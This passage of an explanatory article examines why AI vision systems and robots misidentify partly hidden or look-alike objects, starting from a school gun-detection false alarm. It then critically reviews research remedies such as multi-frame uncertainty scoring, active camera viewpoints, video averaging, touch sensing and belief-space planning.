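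Allen is Black, and his grandfather asked whether racial bias had played a part. The district replied that alerts are based on objects, not individuals. That doesn't fully answer the question, because how a program classifies an object can depend on what surrounds it, including the person holding it. This case alone isn't enough to tell whether that happened, but comparing alerts for the same bag held in the same way by different people would help.

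The district responded with annual retraining. Principals with concerns are to call the district's safety director or the executive director of schools, and the police department will remind school officers of the procedure after hours. These steps address how the cancelled alert reached the police, but they don't make the software less likely to flag another bag.

On 7 November, police searched another school in the county, Parkville High, after an Omnilert alert and found no threat. *AI alert system that mistook student’s Doritos for a gun* (2025) describes this as a second false alarm. We don't know what the camera recorded, so we can't tell whether a look-alike caused the alert.

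## Experiments that give the system more information

The school officials who cancelled the Omnilert alert needed only a careful look at the picture. A robot can also look again from another angle, and the result can help show why it misidentified the object the first time. If the same VLM now names the object correctly, the first picture probably lacked a necessary detail. If it still gives the wrong name when the view is clear, the weakness is more likely in the model.

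The weak point in this reasoning is that VLMs often choose their words partly at random, so a second answer can differ from the first even when the picture is the same. A good experiment therefore compares a better view with another view that is no better than the first.

### Doubtful labels in a robot's memory

DAAAM, a system from MIT, helps robots remember what they have seen as they explore a building or campus. It uses a VLM to describe objects and stores the descriptions in a 3D map. MIT's *Could AI tell you where you left your keys?* explains that earlier systems took a few seconds to describe a few objects, which is too slow for a robot that passes hundreds in minutes. DAAAM saves time by picking frames that show several objects clearly. It normally describes each tracked object from one frame, so if the object looks misleading in that frame, the wrong description stays in the map.

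Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026), in *Remember with Confidence*, added a way to find such descriptions. Their system, UQ-DAAAM, captions each object from three frames and calculates an uncertainty score from the VLM's confidence in its words and the disagreement between captions. A text encoder turns each caption into a list of numbers, and the system gives the caption a weight:

γ = exp(α(1 − p))

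Here p is the average probability that the VLM gave to the words it chose, and α, which the team set to 1, controls how much confidence counts. For two captions, leaving out a tiny constant, the score is

u = log[γ₁² γ₂² (1 − c²)]

where c is the similarity of the captions, 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose p is 0.9 for both. If their similarity is 0.95, the score is about −1.9, and if it is 0.6, the score is about −0.05. With three or more captions, the determinant of the table of similarities replaces 1 − c².

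If the score is above a threshold, UQ-DAAAM captions the object from up to two more recorded frames, giving priority to those in which the object is large and central. A language model then merges the captions. It may use only information from the captions, and it gives priority to the later ones where they conflict.

In one case, a metal fence stood in front of the object, and the first three captions described it as a bin, a ceramic vase and a signboard. Better frames narrowed the choice to a dense bush or a tree canopy, and the merged caption included both possibilities. In another case, the guesses in the first captions included a squirrel and a security camera, and better frames showed a chimney.

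### What "resolved" means

UQ-DAAAM resolved 92.3% of the objects it had flagged as doubtful. An object counts as resolved when its uncertainty score falls below the threshold, so this figure measures reduced uncertainty, not accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the resolved labels were correct.

In one case, the first captions of a bicycle rack called it a box, a bin and a mailbox. Given a clearer frame, the VLM called it a phone booth, and the merged caption used that name. The score fell from 0.891 to 0.822, although the new label was as wrong as the old ones. The VLM still misidentified the rack with a clearer view, so a poor picture was not the only problem.

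The score can also fall just because there are more captions. Each new caption changes it by

change in u = log[γ² (1 − f)]

where f is the share of the new caption, measured in the encoder's numbers, that earlier captions already cover. At p = 0.8, γ² is about 1.49, and the score falls whenever f is above 33%. A caption that is nearly two-thirds new can therefore still make the system look more certain. Zhang and colleagues normalise their scores, but they don't describe a correction for the number of captions, so part of the 92.3% may be automatic.

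Two simpler methods resolved 5.6% and 34.2% of the doubtful objects. OKDIARIO's *Confundía una chimenea con una ardilla* attributes the first result to choosing views at random and the second to choosing them by image quality, but the methods also differed in which objects received extra captions. The first spread them randomly over all objects, and the second gave them to objects with poor initial views. UQ-DAAAM used about 8,300 extra captions on 6,324 flagged objects, out of 18,298 in total. The same number spread randomly over all objects would reach at most about 46% of the doubtful ones, so the first method could not have come close to 92.3%.

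A separate experiment varied only the choice of extra frames and kept the flagged objects the same. The system correctly answered 74.1% of descriptive questions about the robot's surroundings when the extra frames were chosen at random, compared with 76.1% when they showed the object large and central. The difference is small, but it suggests that poor views caused some of the errors.

### Better answers from the same model

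UQ-DAAAM reached 76.1%, compared with 71.1% for the original DAAAM. The best alternative, which used a different measure of uncertainty, reached 74.3%. Over three runs, the standard deviations were 0.9 points for UQ-DAAAM and 1.2 for this alternative, so the 1.8-point lead could be due to chance. The average error in locating objects fell from 41.8 to 37.8 metres overall, but rose from 53.5 to 58.9 metres in the test's "long" category.

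Most of the gain in descriptive answers came from the additional frames. Merging only the first three captions gave 72.8%, while using the single best caption from all the frames gave 75.4%, close to the full system's 76.1%. Every version used the same captioning VLM.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts mistakes, using LLaVA-1.5's answers to three sets of questions about single pictures. On the two harder sets, a wrong answer received a lower uncertainty score than a right one about a quarter of the time. Their table shows that a rival measure, EigenScore, was a better guide on all three sets to when a model should abstain, although they write that their own score was the best.

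MIT's announcement, which Science X republished as *Chimney or squirrel?*, makes the results sound broader than they are. It says the method resolves ambiguities for about 92% of the objects in the robot's environment, but the correct figure is 92.3% of the flagged objects, or about 32% of all objects. The "5%" improvement in descriptions is the five-point rise in correct answers. The announcement also describes real-time corrections, but in the experiments the extra captioning ran while the program was shutting down, for up to five minutes. The rest of the system processed 13.5 frames a second on one graphics card.

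The announcement's main example is a wall-mounted defibrillator that a robot has stored under the label "fire extinguisher". UQ-DAAAM would correct the label if the captions disagreed. If the defibrillator resembled an extinguisher from every recorded angle, the captions would probably agree and the system would not flag the label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that several views can lead to the same mistake.

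In one of the paper's own examples, more views helped the VLM recognise that a distant sculpture showed an animal, but not that it was a sculpture. From far away, the VLM described it as a person with a lanyard, a landscape painting and a mannequin. Closer frames produced "giraffe" and "horse". The merged caption kept both names and included soft eyes and long eyelashes, but didn't identify the animal as a sculpture.

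### Moving the camera

UQ-DAAAM can choose only among frames the camera has already recorded. *EgoReveal* (Kurihara, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the robot look for a better view before grasping. The robot has a camera on one arm and a gripper on another. People wearing smart glasses demonstrated the task, and the robot learned from their viewpoint changes how to move its camera when something partly hides the target.

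While the camera moves, software finds the target by comparing the image with a reference picture, checks its colours and measures its visible area. The system tracks how fast this area changes:

slope = (Sₜ − Sₜ₋ₖ) / k

Sₜ is the visible area now and Sₜ₋ₖ is the area k frames earlier. When the slope is close to zero, the gripping arm takes over for the rest of the attempt. A slope near zero shows that the visible area has stopped changing much, but not that the whole target is visible. If the camera got stuck behind the cereal box, the visible area of the toy car would also stay constant.

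EgoReveal completed the task more reliably than robots with fixed cameras when the target was partly hidden at the start, so the fixed view probably caused some failures. A better view also gives the gripper more accurate positions, so this result isn't direct evidence about recognition. The method doesn't cover targets that are completely hidden, and a look-alike with similar colours might pass its checks.

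### Combining many bad views

When a car drives behind a hedge, there may be no good angle at all. Scattered cover of this kind did the most damage in the picture tests. Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers (2026), in *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video*, recover the object by shifting the frames of a video so that it stays in one place, then averaging them:

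average(u, v) = (1/T) × Σ Iₜ(u + (t − r)a, v + (t − r)b)

Iₜ is frame t, T is the number of frames and r is the frame to reconstruct. The object moves a pixels horizontally and b vertically per frame. Both a and b are unknown, so the program searches for the values that maximise the average's contrast in a small window. At the right values, the object becomes clearer and the leaves blur.

To test this, the team generated 300 videos of a cartoon ape moving behind triangles. In the densest set, the triangles hid about 90.5% of the view, but 84.0% of the ape was visible in at least one of roughly 26 frames. If each frame had hidden places independently of the others, the expected share would be

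1 − 0.905²⁶ ≈ 0.93

The actual share was lower, presumably because neighbouring frames hide some of the same places. Even so, the video as a whole showed most of the ape, though each frame showed only a small part of it.

The team then gave the reconstructed images to an off-the-shelf classifier with no special training for the task. At about 90% cover, it made 68% fewer mistakes than on the original frames. The classifier was the same, so the cover must have caused most of the original mistakes, rather than the classifier not knowing the objects' names.

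The method works only if the object and the cover move relative to each other in the camera's view. With a fixed camera and a car parked behind a hedge, every frame would show the same fragments. The program also assumes steady movement in a straight line. At 90% cover, each point in the averaged image is roughly one part object to nine parts leaves. That may be enough to recognise a car, but it could erase the small screw that identifies a toy.

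### Filling the gap with a guess

Another approach is to draw the hidden part. The system in *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* uses a small VLM to decide whether an object is heavily hidden. If it is, GPT-4o estimates the object's full extent at three sizes and describes what the hidden part probably looks like. An image generator fills the smallest area first and moves to a larger one if the drawn object touches its edge.

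The researchers scored the outline of each completed object by dividing the area it shares with the true outline by the total area the two cover. For the most heavily hidden objects in one collection, the system scored 75.1% and the best earlier method scored 64.8%. Overall, the system improved outlines by 5.49% but recognition of the completed objects by only 2.92%.

The small gain in recognition isn't surprising, because the drawing contains no new measurement, and neither does viewpoint imagination in the robot trials. The drawing can give a classifier a more familiar picture, but it can also reinforce a mistake. If the small VLM labels the half-hidden toy "car", the generator may draw the rear of a real car, and the completed picture will match the wrong label better than the original did.

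### Identifying objects by touch

Touch sensing doesn't need light or a clear line of sight. In *GLoTouch*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a robot a 3D model of a target and had it find the matching object among five in a container, without any camera image. The robot first moves a thin probe around with its gripper until the probe bumps into something. From several contacts, it estimates each object's position, height and rough outline. It then puts down the probe and squeezes each object at several heights with touch-sensitive fingertips. Finally, it picks up the object whose measurements best match the model.

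The robot retrieved the right object in 76.0% of real trials and 84.0% of simulated ones. Choosing at random among the five objects would succeed at most 20% of the time. The probe makes the first stage much more accurate. In a test on a square block, it located the centre to within 0.37 mm, compared with an error of 3.15 mm when the bare gripper bumped into the block.

GLoTouch doesn't use a VLM, so its results show what touch can add but not how a VLM would use that information. The robot has to know how many objects there are and be able to reach each one from above. GLoTouch compares shapes, which would let it tell a toy car from a toy van or a can from a photograph of one. Two cans with different labels would feel the same, as would a tool and an exact plastic copy of it if the robot measured only shape.

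### Planning for more than one reading

A robot can sometimes act sensibly without finding out which name for an object is right. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) describes a simulated robot that has to put a book on a shelf. A radio stands behind the robot's empty gripper, and the VLM misclassifies the gripper as holding the book. With an ordinary planner, the robot goes to the shelf, detects the mistake there and has to plan again.

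Their system, RoVLaP, asks the VLM whether each relevant fact is true, false or impossible to tell, and reads the probabilities of these answers. If "impossible to tell" is the most likely answer, the picture doesn't change the robot's estimate. Otherwise the system updates the odds that the fact is true:

new odds = old odds × p(true) / p(false)

The system then lists possible situations from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and looks for one plan that works in all of them. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to the book being in the gripper, but the book is actually elsewhere. With a threshold of 90%, the plan has to work in both cases, so it must include fetching the book. With a threshold of 75%, the system would plan only for the case where the book is in the gripper.

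The benefit therefore depends on the VLM having low confidence when it is wrong. Repeated pictures of the same radio can raise that confidence without adding real evidence. Starting from even odds, three pictures that each favour the wrong reading by four to one would raise its odds to 64 to one, a probability of 98.5%.

In simulated homes, RoVLaP completed more tasks than a planner that treated the VLM's answers as certain. The VLM's uncertainty must therefore have contained useful information, which is consistent with the signs of unexpressed uncertainty that researchers found inside other models. But when a scene can be interpreted in two ways, there isn't always a plan that is safe for both. A robot that can't tell which of two toys is the car can bring both, but it can't safely give a patient two similar medicines because it can't tell them apart.

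### Costs, and where each remedy helps

These studies used different tasks, so their success rates can't be ranked. The table compares what each remedy adds and what it requires. The last two columns are partly inference, because none of the studies tested partial hiding and resemblance between objects separately with the same method.

| Remedy | Added information | Main cost | Hidden parts | Look-alikes |
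|---|---|---|---|---|
| UQ-DAAAM | Other recorded frames | About 1.3 extra captions per flagged object | Helps if another frame shows more | Helps if the captions disagree and another frame shows the difference |
| EgoReveal | A new view | A second arm, a depth camera and time to move | Helps with partly hidden targets | Untested |
| Video averaging | Many partial views | Movement and a search for the right shifts | Helps with scattered cover | May blur small differences |
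| Guided completion | A guess from learned knowledge | Calls to GPT-4o and an image generator | Helps a little | May reinforce the wrong name |
| GLoTouch | Shape measured by contact | Force and touch sensors, and a visit to every object | Helps if the gripper can reach | Helps if the shapes differ |
| RoVLaP | Probabilities behind the VLM's answers | Planning for several situations | Helps if the VLM expresses doubt | Helps if the VLM expresses doubt |

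Moving the camera or touching the object can help with both partly hidden objects and look-alikes, if it reveals a part that differs. For the toy car behind the cereal box, a view from the other side could show both the hidden half and the identifying screw. Touch takes longer and may knock the object over, but it works in the dark.

When a look-alike is already in full view, a different kind of measurement may help. Depth data, for example, helped PointVLA tell a photograph on a conveyor belt from a real object. If the distinguishing detail is visible but the model doesn't use it, training can help without a new sensor, as it did in TWIN, which used pairs of similar products.

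RoVLaP's planning can require a lot of computation when many facts are uncertain. Thirteen yes/no facts allow 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations, though the system may need to consider only the few most likely ones. RoVLaP also needs access to the probabilities behind the VLM's answers, which some commercial services don't provide. UQ-DAAAM needs such probabilities for its confidence weights, but its simpler version, which used only disagreement between equally weighted captions, still reached 75.2% on the descriptive questions.
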